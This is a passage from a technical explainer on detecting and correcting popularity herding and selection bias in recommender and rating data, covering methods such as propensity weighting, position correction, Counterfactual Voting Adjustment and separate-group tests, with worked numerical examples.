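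One possible solution is for the platform to ask how the hotel compared with the traveller's expectations, which removes the effect of her private tastes from her answer. Suppose a hotel has a score of 4, but she expects 4.5 because she loves its waterfront location. Her stay is worth 4.2 to her, so she reports −0.3. The platform adds this to its own score and gets 3.7, which is her experience without the 0.5 for the waterfront. Schmit and Riquelme haven't tested whether people can answer such a question reliably, and this approach can't help a platform that records only clicks.

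When feedback is unbiased, differences in taste help correct wrong scores, because some travellers will choose a low-scoring hotel that suits them and then rate it. Schmit and Riquelme prove that with unbiased feedback, and tastes varied enough for every item to be someone's choice, the total loss from poor choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, even if the platform doesn't persuade anyone to try unpopular hotels. Their guarantee allows for very large losses at first when there are many items, but the losses in their simulations were much smaller.

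Removing private tastes from ratings may not help more complex recommenders as much. Schmit and Riquelme simulated 2,000 users and 500 items with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. The recommender worked best when it learned from ratings of randomly assigned items. When it learned from choices users made with the help of perfect recommendations, it was barely better than no recommender. Removing private tastes from the ratings didn't solve the problem, probably because the data still contained few examples of poor matches.

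The model also assumes that users can see every item. If a traveller sees only the 20 highest-scoring hotels, she can't choose a lower-scoring one on the waterfront that would have suited her, and its score stays wrong.

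## How to tell whether a dataset is affected

An analyst can rarely estimate λ from one film's ratings, or even tell whether viewers influence one another. To find out, she needs cases where a popularity cue or an option's exposure changed for reasons unrelated to how much people like the option. The cases she can find depend on what the log contains.

### What the log contains

The analyst should first check whether the log records, for each choice, the options on the screen, their positions, the counts or ratings beside them, and the exact time. She needs the positions to measure the effect of rank, and the times to tell which choices came before a cue appeared. If the log lists only users and items, she can measure little more than how concentrated the choices are on a few items.

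An analyst can sometimes reconstruct missing fields. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that by default ranks answers by up-votes minus down-votes. An analyst can therefore use the order of the votes to estimate each answer's vote count and rank when each new vote arrived, but not to identify people who read an answer and didn't vote.

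Reconstructed counts can be wrong, for example because a site updates its counters only once a day or deletes fake votes afterwards. Comparing a few counts with saved screenshots would reveal such errors. The analyst should also ask when engineers changed the page design or the ranking rule, because such changes make some tests possible and invalidate others.

### Concentration measures

The Gini coefficient and catalogue coverage are easy to compute and help to show where the data are thin. They can't show why.

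Chance alone can produce a high Gini coefficient in a small dataset. If people make 100 independent choices among 48 equally good songs, the coefficient will be about 0.37, slightly above the average in the MusicLab worlds that showed download counts and arranged the songs in a random grid. With 10,000 choices, it will be about 0.04. Coefficients are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar numbers of choices and items. Even in a large dataset, a high coefficient may mean only that some songs are much better than others.

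High catalogue coverage can be misleading. If a service with 1,000 films shows one of them a million times and the other 999 once each, its coverage is 100%, but it has almost no evidence about those 999.

### The reflection problem

A natural next check is whether people choose what others around them choose. They usually do, but Manski points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) that this has more than one explanation. Members of a group may influence one another, or they may share tastes and circumstances that would have led them to the same choices anyway. Manski named the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem and set it out in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1993.

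In a simple version of his model, a person's expected behaviour is

y = βm + γz,

where m is the average behaviour of the person's group, z is a trait that affects behaviour directly, and β is the strength of social influence. Suppose z is the number of jazz clubs in a person's town and y is the hours of jazz she plays each month. Everyone in a town has the same z, so the town's average must satisfy m = βm + γz, which gives m = γz/(1 − β).

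If each extra club goes with 2 more hours of jazz, γ/(1 − β) is 2. That fits γ = 2 and β = 0, where each club adds 2 hours directly and people don't influence one another. It fits γ = 1 and β = 0.5 equally well, where each club adds 1 hour directly and people's influence on one another adds another. Data on more listeners or more towns won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same averages.

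The analyst's choice of groups can also determine what she finds. In an example from Manski, an analyst knows each student's ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, and that only ability could affect achievement directly, the data will be consistent with pure imitation. If she assumes that students follow others of the same ethnicity, and that both traits could affect achievement directly, the same data will be consistent with no imitation.

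Manski proves that in the linear model β can be estimated only if the traits that define the groups and the traits that directly affect behaviour are moderately related. The analyst must also know which groups people respond to. These results assume that groups don't differ in unobserved ways, but real groups usually do.

Timestamps alone don't show whether a song's early listeners influenced later ones, since both groups may simply like jazz. The remaining checks therefore look for changes in cues or exposure that shared taste can't explain.

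### Before and after a cue appears

Suppose an app shop starts displaying download counts on 1 March. If the counts influence people, choices should shift at once from apps with low counts to apps with high counts. Say the ten most downloaded apps had 30% of choices in February and 36% in March. If their share was already rising by 2 points a month, only 4 of the 6 points need explaining, and a new page layout launched on the same day could account for those. Comparing the shop with a similar one that made no changes would help to rule out a seasonal trend.

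The analyst can also ask people to rate an item before and after they see its average rating. A move towards the average suggests influence, but someone who first gives an unusually harsh rating will often soften it on second thoughts, even if she ignores the average. Some participants should therefore rate twice without seeing the average, for comparison.

### Rounding and rank swaps

Many sites round the average ratings they display. If a shop rounds to the nearest half star, a kettle averaging 3.74 shows 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 shows 4. Buyers should like the two kettles about equally, so a jump in sales at 3.75 is probably an effect of the display. Suppose 5% of the people who see a kettle just below 3.75 buy it, compared with 6% just above. With 10,000 showings on each side, that difference is about three times its standard error.

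The check needs the exact average rating at the time of each choice as well as the displayed one. It can mislead if sellers buy fake reviews to get past a rounding point, which would leave suspiciously many products just above it. It can also mislead if shoppers can filter for "4 stars and up", because the extra half star then affects who sees a product as well as what they think of it. The result applies only to products near a rounding point, and it measures the effect of an extra half star rather than the effect of showing ratings at all.

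Swaps between neighbouring positions provide a similar test of exposure. Suppose songs A and B have 1,204 and 1,203 downloads and keep changing places between third and fourth on a chart:

| | Click rate in third place | Click rate in fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| Song A | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Song B | 7.8% | 6.0% |

Each of the two songs gets about 30% more clicks when it is in third place, although people like them almost equally and their counts barely change. A learner that didn't account for position would attribute the extra clicks to a preference for whichever song happened to be ahead.

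The swap must not result from a change in demand. If B overtook A because B's singer had just won an award, B's extra clicks would partly reflect the award. Many swaps between the same two songs are safer evidence than a single swap. Swaps between first and second place are harder to interpret because they also change which song leads, and people can be very sensitive to that.

### Models of the whole voting history

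Comparisons at rounding points and near ties use only a small part of a log. Liu and colleagues use the whole log. They model the log-odds that each vote is positive as the sum of four terms, for the answer's quality, the share of its earlier votes that were positive, its rank and its relative length. If the weight on the share of positive votes were 1, raising that share from 50% to 90% would raise the chance of a positive vote from 60% to 69%.

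This approach assumes that, apart from length, nothing affects both an answer's past votes or rank and the next voter's response in a way the model doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For example, if an author improves an answer after a week, its later votes will be more favourable and its vote count will be higher. A model that treats quality as fixed will count some of the improvement's effect as herding.

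A study of 120 StackExchange communities found high conformity on mathematical sites and low conformity on "meta" sites. It attributes the high conformity in mathematics to the content being exact and provable. But people who check a proof separately will also tend to agree, so this may partly be the reflection problem again. The quality term should account for some of that agreement, though perhaps not all.

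### A group with random exposure

If a service has shown randomly selected options to a small random group of users, the analyst can compare their choices with everyone else's. Suppose she finds these choice rates for two films:

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 10% of showings | 5% of showings |
| Random exposure, view counts visible | 7% | 5% |
| Random exposure, view counts hidden | 6% | 6% |

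On the normal service, A seems twice as appealing as B. Random exposure removes the advantage A gets from better positions and from a recommender that shows it mainly to likely fans, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Hiding the counts removes the rest of A's advantage. Without the last row, the analyst might conclude that people really prefer A, because random exposure alone doesn't remove influence distortion.

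These comparisons require a record of what the random group saw. They can be misleading if people with random lists get bored and leave, since those who stay may be unusually patient or have unusual tastes. The group is also often too small to provide much information about individual items. For example, if 10,000 showings are spread randomly across 5,000 films, each film is shown about twice.

### Separate groups

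The most direct test for popularity feedback is to divide people at random into groups that see only their own group's choices, as in MusicLab. Suppose a service has eight such groups, and half of all people would choose song A over song B if they judged alone. With 200 independent choices per group, A's share would vary between groups by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

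If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, the variance is more than 11 times what chance would produce. With eight groups, chance alone would give a standard deviation above 5 points only about once in 20 times, and one of 12 points almost never. Because the groups were randomly assigned, shared taste can't explain the spread, so choices within the groups must have affected one another. In the linear herding model with a constant λ, a spread of 12 points corresponds to a λ of about 0.4.

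Weak herding is much easier to miss. If λ were 0.75, the expected spread would be 4.9 points, and a test with eight groups would miss the herding more than half the time. A test with fifty groups would detect it more than 90% of the time. An analyst with few groups can also combine results for many songs.

Repeated choices by the same person can make a dataset look affected by herding when it isn't. If each group's 200 choices came from 50 people who each chose one song four times, the standard deviation would be 7.1 points even if no one influenced anyone else. The analyst can avoid this by counting each person once. Groups that form naturally, such as countries or schools, bring back the reflection problem because their tastes may differ.

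Visible counts, a ranking based on each group's choices, and a recommender trained separately for each group would all produce a large spread, so the spread alone doesn't identify the cause. A normal spread doesn't prove that people chose independently either, because an influence that is the same everywhere moves all the groups together. If every group sees the same "editor's pick" badge on A, for example, A's share might be close to 70% in all of them.

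### Estimating λ

An analyst can also use separate groups to estimate λ. Suppose that after 50 ratings a film has 60% thumbs up in one group and 30% in another. If 40% of people like the film and λ is 0.1, the next rating has a 58% chance of being a thumbs up in the first group and a 31% chance in the second. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 27, so λ is 1 − 27/30 = 0.1. If λ were 0.33, the gap would shrink to 20 points.

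In practice, each group provides only one fifty-first rating, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so the analyst has to combine many groups. Knyazev and Oosterhuis propose finding the values of λ that make the ratings across all the groups most probable. They let λ change as ratings accumulate, but assume it changes the same way in every group and for every item included. If the film's true approval rate is unknown, the average over all the groups can stand in for it, because that average is unbiased in their model. To predict λ for later ratings, they fit a smooth curve to the estimates.

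They tried this on simulated data for one item, with 20 groups of 100 ratings each. For the nth rating,

true λ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^(n−1)

estimated λ = 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.92^(n−1).

The estimate is close at first, at 0.47 for the 20th rating when the true value is 0.44. By the 50th rating it is 0.34, twice the true value of 0.17, and it eventually settles at 0.33 instead of 0.1. Errors fade much more slowly at 0.1 than at 0.33, so an analyst who trusted this estimate would greatly overestimate how quickly more ratings would reduce them.

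Knyazev and Oosterhuis report only one such fit, so another simulation might give a closer estimate. But the simulated raters followed the linear model exactly, and the fitted curve had the right form. An analyst can't count on either condition with real people. More groups, or more items that share the same λ, should improve the estimate.

### Attention or preference

An analyst may know that people influence one another without knowing whether they affect what others notice or what others like. *Peer Effects in Random Consideration Sets* (2019), an early paper by Kashaev and Lazzati, explains that both kinds of influence make friends' choices more alike. If friends affect only what people notice, people keep the same preferences but may miss the option they would like best.

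Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao (2023), in *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences*, show how to separate friends' effects on attention from their effects on preference when the same people choose repeatedly. In their model, a person first notices some options and then chooses among them. The probability of choosing game A is the probability of noticing it multiplied by the probability of choosing it once noticed. If a friend affects only attention, that friend's influence multiplies the chance of choosing A by the same factor whatever other friends are playing. If a friend affects preference, the factor changes with the competition from other games.

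In one of their simulated examples, retold here with names, Ann can play game A, game B or nothing, and pays attention to what Ben and Cara last played:

| | Chance that Ann plays A | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ben switches from nothing to A while Cara plays nothing | 20.9% → 62.7% | 3.0 |
| Ben switches from nothing to A while Cara plays B | 9.3% → 28.0% | 3.0 |
| Cara switches from nothing to A while Ben plays nothing | 20.9% → 70.8% | 3.4 |
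| Cara switches from nothing to A while Ben plays B | 15.1% → 64.1% | 4.2 |

Ben's factor stays at 3, so he only makes Ann more likely to notice A. Cara's factor rises when Ben plays B because she makes Ann like A more, which matters most when Ann has also noticed B and must choose between them.

The method needs at least two options besides doing nothing and at least two friends who influence the person. It also needs a long record of repeated choices made while friendships and tastes stay stable, so it doesn't suit rare purchases such as cars. Exact times for each choice are best, though regular snapshots can be enough under some conditions. If the log omits occasions when someone considered a change and decided against it, the analyst has to assume how often people reconsider.

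The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. With only four people and three options, the other three people's choices can form 27 combinations, and the analyst has to estimate Ann's choice probabilities for each one. In 1,000 simulations with about 800 choices per person, Kashaev and colleagues always detected that Ben and Cara influenced Ann. But they correctly classified Ben as affecting only attention in 67% of simulations, and correctly ruled this out for Cara in only 37%. With 10,000 choices per person, these figures rose to 81% and 79%.

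They applied a simpler model with more assumptions to real data on where two Chinese tea chains, Heytea and Nayuki, opened shops in 71 cities up to the end of 2020. Each chain's only choice in a city was whether to open a shop, so comparing factors couldn't separate attention from profitability. The model therefore assumed that shops in neighbouring cities affect whether a chain considers a city, but not how profitable a new shop there would be. The estimated probability that a chain considered an average city by the end of the period was 0.03 for Heytea and 0.82 for Nayuki. A model that assumed both chains always considered every city greatly underestimated how likely Heytea was to open a shop in a city it did consider.

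The main results held when Kashaev and colleagues let a chain's own nearby shops affect profits, but separating attention from profitability still depends largely on assumptions.

| Check | Data needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient and catalogue coverage | Choices and recommendations per item | How uneven the data are, but not why |
| Before and after a cue appears | Dates of choices and display changes; a comparison group | Effect of introducing the cue |
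| Rounding points | Exact and displayed values at each choice | Effect of a small change in the cue |
| Swaps of neighbouring ranks | Showings, positions and choices over time | Effect of position |
| Model of voting history | Order of votes, with earlier votes and rank at each one | Effects of herding and position, if the model omits no important common cause |
| Random exposure | A random group and a record of what it saw | Effect of ranking and targeting; also of cues, if some users don't see them |
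| Separate groups | Random assignment and cues specific to each group | Whether choices within groups affect one another; an estimate of λ |
| Friends' repeated choices | Long histories that include what friends had chosen at the time | Whether friends affect attention or preference |

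## Correcting data already collected

An analyst who knows what is wrong with a log can sometimes correct her estimates without collecting new choices. She can reweight the responses to correct for selection bias and adjust their values to correct for influence distortion.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a film service has 1,000 users, and 100 of them are fans of a certain director. His new film appeals to 80% of the fans and 20% of the other 900 users, so 260 users, or 26%, like it. Each fan rates the film with probability 0.5, and everyone else with probability 0.05. On average, the log will contain 50 ratings from fans, 40 of them favourable, and 45 from other users, 9 of them favourable. The raw share of favourable ratings is 49/95, or 52%, which is twice the true figure.

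The probabilities 0.5 and 0.05 are propensities, the chances that a given person's response to a given option reaches the log. Inverse propensity weighting divides each response by its propensity. A fan's rating then counts for 2 people, because about half the fans gave one, and anyone else's counts for 20:

(40/0.5 + 9/0.05) / 1,000 = (80 + 180) / 1,000 = 26%.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought these weights, which survey statisticians had long used, to recommenders. An analyst can use them to train a recommender, by dividing its error on each recorded rating by that rating's propensity, and to evaluate a finished one.

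Schnabel and colleagues showed that such a judgement can be badly wrong without weights. They used a partly synthetic table containing every user's rating of every film, and revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ones less likely to appear. One recommender predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users would give four stars. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse recommender look much better. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered both true values.

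### Small and zero propensities

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because it depends heavily on a few people. If users decide separately whether to rate the film, its typical error is

√(80 × 0.5/0.5 + 180 × 0.95/0.05) / 1,000 = 5.9 percentage points.

Nearly all of this error comes from the 180 other users who like the film rather than the 80 fans who do, because each rating from the other users counts for 20 people. The 95 weighted ratings are about as informative as 55 ratings from randomly chosen users.

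If the other users' propensity were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the typical error would rise to 19 points. On average, the log would contain 0.9 favourable ratings from outside the fan group, and each would count for 200 people. With a typical set of ratings from fans, the estimate would be 8% if the log contained no favourable ratings from other users, 28% if it contained one and 48% if it contained two. There would be none 41% of the time.

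If the other 900 users never rate the film, their propensity is zero and the analyst has no ratings from them to weight. The formula gives 8%, since it counts only the 80 fans who like the film. The true share could be anything from 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the other 900 like it. Schnabel and colleagues therefore require every propensity to be above zero.

Clipping reduces the noise by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each rating from the other users counts for 10 people instead of 20, and the typical random error falls from 5.9 points to 3.1. But the estimate now averages 17%, so clipping does more harm than good in this example. It is more useful when a few ratings have very large weights.

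Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. Suppose 55 of the other users happen to rate the film instead of 45, and 11 of them like it. Ordinary weighting then estimates that 30% of users like the film and 90% dislike it, an impossible total of 120%. The weights add up to 50 × 2 + 55 × 20 = 1,200, and dividing by 1,200 instead of 1,000 gives 25% and 75%. Self-normalisation adds a small bias, but Schnabel and colleagues found that it made estimates of rating errors more stable, in one case reducing their spread from 0.015 stars to 0.005. It did not help with a measure of ranking quality.

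### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction of each user's response, then uses the recorded responses to correct the predictions:

estimate = average over all users of [prediction + (response − prediction)/propensity].

The second term is included only for users who responded. Knyazev and Oosterhuis credit Wang and colleagues (2019) with proposing this estimator for recommenders.

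Suppose the analyst correctly predicts that 80% of fans will like the film, but wrongly predicts 50% for everyone else. Her predictions average 53%. The other users' 45 ratings should then include 22.5 favourable ones, but the log has only 9. Dividing the shortfall of 13.5 by 0.05 gives 270 people, or 27 points, which brings the estimate down to the true 26%. The method also works if the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, because there is then no shortfall to correct:

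| | Propensities correct | Other users' propensity taken as 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions correct | 26% | 26% |
| 50% predicted for other users | 26% | 39.5% |

Doubly robust estimation thus protects the analyst if one of the two models is wrong, but not if both are. It reduces noise only to the extent that the predictions distinguish between users. In this example, even correct predictions reduce the typical error only from 5.9 points to 5.2, because they don't identify which of the other users like the film.

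Inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation can also be biased by a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause that affects both whether people respond and what they think (*PUID*, 2026). For example, if the service doesn't know who the fans are, it can estimate only one propensity for everyone, 95/1,000. Every rating then gets the same weight, and the estimate is 52% again.

### What recent tests have found

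A service knows the propensities exactly if it decides at random what to show and always gets a response. Otherwise it has to estimate them. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes methods that add a small unbiased dataset to the main log, fit the propensities and predictions to both datasets, and penalise differences between the two results. Even a small unbiased dataset can be useful. In the film example, an estimate from the opinions of 100 randomly chosen users would have a typical error of 4.4 points, which is smaller than the error from the weighted log.

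Weighting can also improve one measure of a recommender while making another worse. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found in simulations that weighting made predicted ratings more accurate even when most of the data came from random exposure. But when selection bias was weak, an unweighted model ranked items better. An analyst who needs a ranking should therefore test the ranking itself, not just the accuracy of predicted ratings.

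Few researchers have checked whether corrections keep working when a recommender repeatedly retrains on its own data. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction in live experiments or in simulations with repeated retraining. Ten of the 24 included a test with real users, and 13 measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness. The review also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first and failed later. A good result on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a correction will break a popularity feedback loop.

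### Correcting for position

People are more likely to notice an item placed high on a page. An analyst can correct for this by dividing an item's click rate by its chance of being noticed, called its propensity. Suppose everyone notices the first item and 20% of people notice the fifth. If song A gets 30 clicks from 100 showings in first place and song B gets 10 clicks from 100 showings in fifth place, then 30% of the people who noticed A clicked on it, compared with 50% (10 of 20) for B.

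Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, corrected for position at the online retailer Zalando without such weights, which they considered noisy and hard to get right. During training, their model added a number for the item's position to a score for how well the item suited the customer. When ranking items for a new customer, the model gave every item the same default position, so position no longer affected the order.

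This approach can remove any extra clicks that come from position, including clicks from people who trust the top result more, whereas dividing by the chance of being noticed corrects only for attention. But the model can separate position from appeal only if similar items appear in different places. Good items are usually near the top, so a model that is too flexible may attribute some of the effect of their quality to their position.

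Dzhoha and colleagues therefore limited how large the position numbers could become. They trained on 250 million browsing and search sessions from 71 million customers. In an offline test, the tightest limit they report reduced the average popularity of the top six recommendations by 4.3%, with no significant change in estimated relevance. The loosest limit reduced popularity by 14.7% but also reduced relevance by 2.7%, which suggests the model had started to remove real quality.

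In a live test lasting several weeks, the correction had no detectable effect on customer engagement or financial results, but it clearly reduced the advantage of popular items. The average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and the share of the catalogue that accounted for the first 10% of interactions grew by 3.1%. Dzhoha and colleagues argue that position correction can spread exposure more evenly even when it doesn't improve ranking enough to detect in the short term. More even exposure doesn't prove that the estimated preferences are more accurate.

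### Subtracting the crowd's part

Propensity weighting relies on each recorded response being true. Suppose a high displayed average leads an extra 10 in every 100 people to rate the film favourably, so that 90% of fans and 30% of other users do so. Even with perfect propensities, weighting gives (45/0.5 + 13.5/0.05)/1,000 = 36%. This is 10 percentage points too high, because weighting corrects for who responded but not for the influence of the displayed average.

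If p is the share of people who would like the film independently, the linear herding model implies that on average

response = λp + (1 − λ) × earlier average.

Solving for p gives an estimate from a single response, which Knyazev and Oosterhuis adapted from similar corrections for clicks:

corrected response = (response − (1 − λ) × earlier average) / λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1, 60% of people like the film and the earlier average is 80%. A thumbs up becomes (1 − 0.72)/0.1 = 2.8, and a thumbs down becomes (0 − 0.72)/0.1 = −7.2. These values make no sense as individual opinions, but the next rating has a 78% chance of being a thumbs up, so their average is 0.78 × 2.8 − 0.22 × 7.2 = 0.6, the true share. The result is the same whether the earlier average was too high or too low, so an early error no longer affects later estimates.

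The price is noise, because dividing by λ magnifies the randomness in each rating. The variance formula that Knyazev and Oosterhuis derive gives the following typical errors, in percentage points, when λ is known to be 0.1 after the first rating:

| Number of ratings | Plain average | Average of corrected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 79 |
| 100 | 36 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.5 |

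The correction helps much less when herding is weak. If λ is 0.6, it reduces the typical error after 10,000 ratings only from 1.0 point to 0.8.

Knyazev and Oosterhuis found a similar pattern in their simulations, in which λ falls over time. With weak herding, the corrected average was not clearly better than the plain average. With strong herding, it approached the truth much faster in the long run, but between about 10 and 1,000 ratings it was less reliable than the plain average. Giving more weight to ratings with a higher λ, which depend more on the rater's independent preference, reduced this drawback.

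They also estimated p by maximum likelihood from the whole sequence of ratings. When λ was known and herding was strong, this estimate's error range was never wider than the plain average's and shrank faster. It seems the safest choice of the three, although they couldn't prove that it is unbiased. Even this method needed more data than would have been needed without herding.

All these corrections depend on a good estimate of λ. In the example above, an analyst who used 0.33 instead of 0.1 would get an average corrected response of (0.78 − 0.67 × 0.8)/0.33 = 74%, so most of the early error would remain. If she used 0.05, she would get 40%, which is too low. When Knyazev and Oosterhuis used their own poor estimate of λ, the corrected estimates were only moderately better than the plain average. They conclude that correcting for herding is still an open problem.

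### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

An analyst who doesn't know the strength of herding can estimate it together with the quality of each item. Counterfactual Voting Adjustment does this with the model of voting history that Liu and colleagues applied to StackExchange. After fitting the model, they calculate how people would vote if every answer had the same range of ranks and earlier votes. The resulting quality score shouldn't depend on an answer's early luck.

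The method gives more weight to votes that were less likely given an answer's rank and earlier votes. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two answers each receive three up-votes, but one is always ranked above the other. The lower-ranked answer gets a higher quality score, 0.486 against 0.466, because fewer up-votes would be expected at its rank. In another example, one answer gets three up-votes and then three down-votes, while a second gets the same votes in alternation. The first gets the lower score because its down-votes went against a favourable majority.

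They tested the method on the 120 largest StackExchange communities, using data up to October 2022. They compared it with the site's ranking by up-votes minus down-votes and with the Chinese Voting Process, an earlier model that corrects for herding but not for position. Nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so they used the positivity of the comments on an answer and the language model GPT-4o's rating of its helpfulness as substitutes.

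On the politics site, the correlation between the ranking by votes and GPT-4o's ranking was 0.08, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The earlier model raised it to 0.21 and the new method to 0.26. Ignoring ties, the new method agreed with GPT-4o on about 63% of pairs of answers, compared with 54% for the vote ranking. With either measure of quality, the new method had the highest correlation of the three in about 75% of communities.

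These results are encouraging but are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. People who write comments can also see the votes, so the same herding may affect both. GPT-4o received the comments together with the answers, so its ratings aren't an independent check. The method also did better in tests on synthetic data, but Liu and colleagues generated those data from their own model.

The correction doesn't help everywhere. In the discussion community for the code-golf site, ranking by votes correlated better with comment sentiment (0.17) than the corrected ranking did (0.11). Liu and colleagues suggest that position affects votes less in some discussion communities, which leaves less for the method to correct.

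### Niche users and popularity penalties

Another approach is to give more weight to people whose choices seem to depend less on popularity. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, studied location check-ins from Gowalla and reviews from Yelp and Amazon. They classified users by activity and by the average popularity of the items they chose. Active users with niche tastes were about a quarter of users but accounted for 38% to 45% of the interactions.

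To measure the value of each group's data, the researchers trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, then retrained it after adding users from one group. In all three datasets, adding active niche users improved recommendations for the original users the most. This may be because active niche users provide evidence about many items that the rest of the log barely covers.

The PAIR method gives more weight to active users and less to popular items. An item's weight is its number of users raised to the power −β. If β is 0.5, an interaction with an item that has 10,000 users counts a tenth as much as one with an item that has 100. Its developers choose β, and a similar setting for user activity, by testing which values give the best recommendations.

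With a simple recommender, PAIR increased the share of relevant items that reached users' top 20 by an average of 20%. With a more advanced one, LightGCN, the average gain was only 1.2%. Much of the improvement came from the item weights. For the simple recommender, item weights alone matched PAIR's result on Gowalla and did slightly better on Yelp. Accounting for user activity helped most with LightGCN on Yelp, where it improved both accuracy and the measure of popularity bias.

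PAIR is a way to improve recommendations, so its weights shouldn't be used to estimate how many people like something. In the film example, the fans are already the most active group, so giving them more weight would push the estimate above 52%. Inverse propensity weighting instead gives more weight to people who rarely respond.

Some other methods penalise popular items. Liu, Weis and colleagues tested one that discourages any link between an item's popularity and its predicted score. For the simple recommender on Gowalla, it increased the share of the catalogue recommended from 66% to 79%, but reduced the share of relevant items in the top 20 from 9.8% to 3.2%. The accuracy loss was much smaller with LightGCN. These accuracy figures use logged interactions, which popularity may have affected, so part of the loss could be in predicting herding. A fall of two thirds still suggests that the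 penalty removed a lot of useful information.

The general objection to such penalties is that good items become popular too. Stoecker and colleagues note that a feedback loop can help when it brings a high-quality item to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether popularity came from quality or from the system. Suppose a service shows songs A and B 1,000 times each, and people choose A 600 times and B 300 times. Dividing each song's choices by its showings correctly preserves A's two-to-one advantage. If an analyst has no record of showings and divides by the number of choices instead, both songs score 1 and the evidence that people prefer A is lost. Dividing by the square root of the number of choices, a common compromise, reduces A's advantage to about 1.4 to one.

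A popularity penalty can still be a reasonable way to add variety or give new sellers a chance when deciding what to show, but it does not make the scores better estimates of what people like.

### Choosing a correction

| Problem | Correction | What it needs | When it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people or options are under-represented | Inverse propensity weighting, preferably self-normalised, or doubly robust estimation | Propensities above zero and data on what affects both responses and opinions | Tiny propensities; hidden confounders |
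| Higher positions get more clicks | Position as a model input, or propensities for each position | Similar items shown in different positions | Items that rarely move |
| A displayed average changes ratings | Maximum likelihood or subtraction of the crowd's part | The order of ratings and a good estimate of λ | Few ratings, for subtraction; a wrong λ |
| Earlier votes and rank both change votes | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment | The full voting history | Unrecorded causes, such as later edits |
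| Recommendations neglect niche tastes | More weight for active niche users and less for popular items | A test of recommendation quality | Estimating average preferences |

If a log has both selection bias and influence distortion, the analyst should correct each response for the crowd's influence and then weight it by the inverse of its propensity. Both steps amplify noise, and their effects multiply. With λ at 0.1 and a propensity of 0.05, changing one thumbs down to a thumbs up raises the estimated number of people who like the film by 200. Such estimates are useful only with very large datasets.

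Sometimes no correction will work. If a group never responds, or the service never shows an option, the log contains no records of them to weight. If every user saw the same "editor's pick" badge beside a song, no comparison within the log can separate the badge's effect from the song's appeal. In an information cascade, λ is effectively zero, so the subtraction formula would divide by zero. Only the choices made before the cascade are useful.

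## Collecting new choices with popularity hidden and exposure randomised

When a log doesn't contain the evidence a learner needs, the only remedy is to collect new choices. A service that controls its own pages can ask people what they think before they see anyone else's opinion, which prevents influence distortion. It can also choose at random what to show them, which prevents selection bias in exposure. It usually needs to do both, because visible counts can still influence people who are shown random items, and hiding the counts provides no data on items that are never shown.

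### Asking before showing

The most direct method is to ask for a rating before showing the average. In *A methodology for learning, analyzing, and mitigating social influence bias* (2014), Krishnan, Patel and colleagues used this method to measure influence as well as avoid it. Visitors to the California Report Card, a rating site meant to encourage political engagement, rated once before and once after seeing the average. The 9,390 ratings gave statistically significant evidence of influence. Krishnan and colleagues then used polynomial regression, which fits a curve to the data, to predict how people would have rated without that influence. Their models reduced the measured bias by 76.3%.

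A service that only wants independent opinions can keep the first ratings. The regression is more useful for correcting ratings that people gave after seeing an average, because a small sample of users who rate both before and after seeing it might be enough to correct everyone else's ratings. This works only if the sample reacts to the average as other users do. People who have already given a rating may be reluctant to change it, so the sample could understate the effect on people who see the average before rating.

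People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the crowd. *To Switch or Not To Switch* (2011) controlled for this in online experiments with pairs of items, such as baby pictures or loveseats. Participants chose from each pair on their own, then chose again later after seeing other people's preferences. A control group saw the same pairs in the same order without those preferences. If, for example, 20% of the first group switched and 8% of the control group did, only the 12-point difference would be evidence of influence, and an analyst without a control group would overstate the effect by two thirds.

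If a service can't change its own pages, researchers can collect judgements elsewhere. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) describes a game in which people judge social media content without popularity cues or rankings, so that their judgements can be compared with the content's popularity on the live site. The players' tastes may differ from those of the site's users, however, so a mismatch doesn't prove that herding distorted the live scores.

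### Hiding, delaying and shuffling

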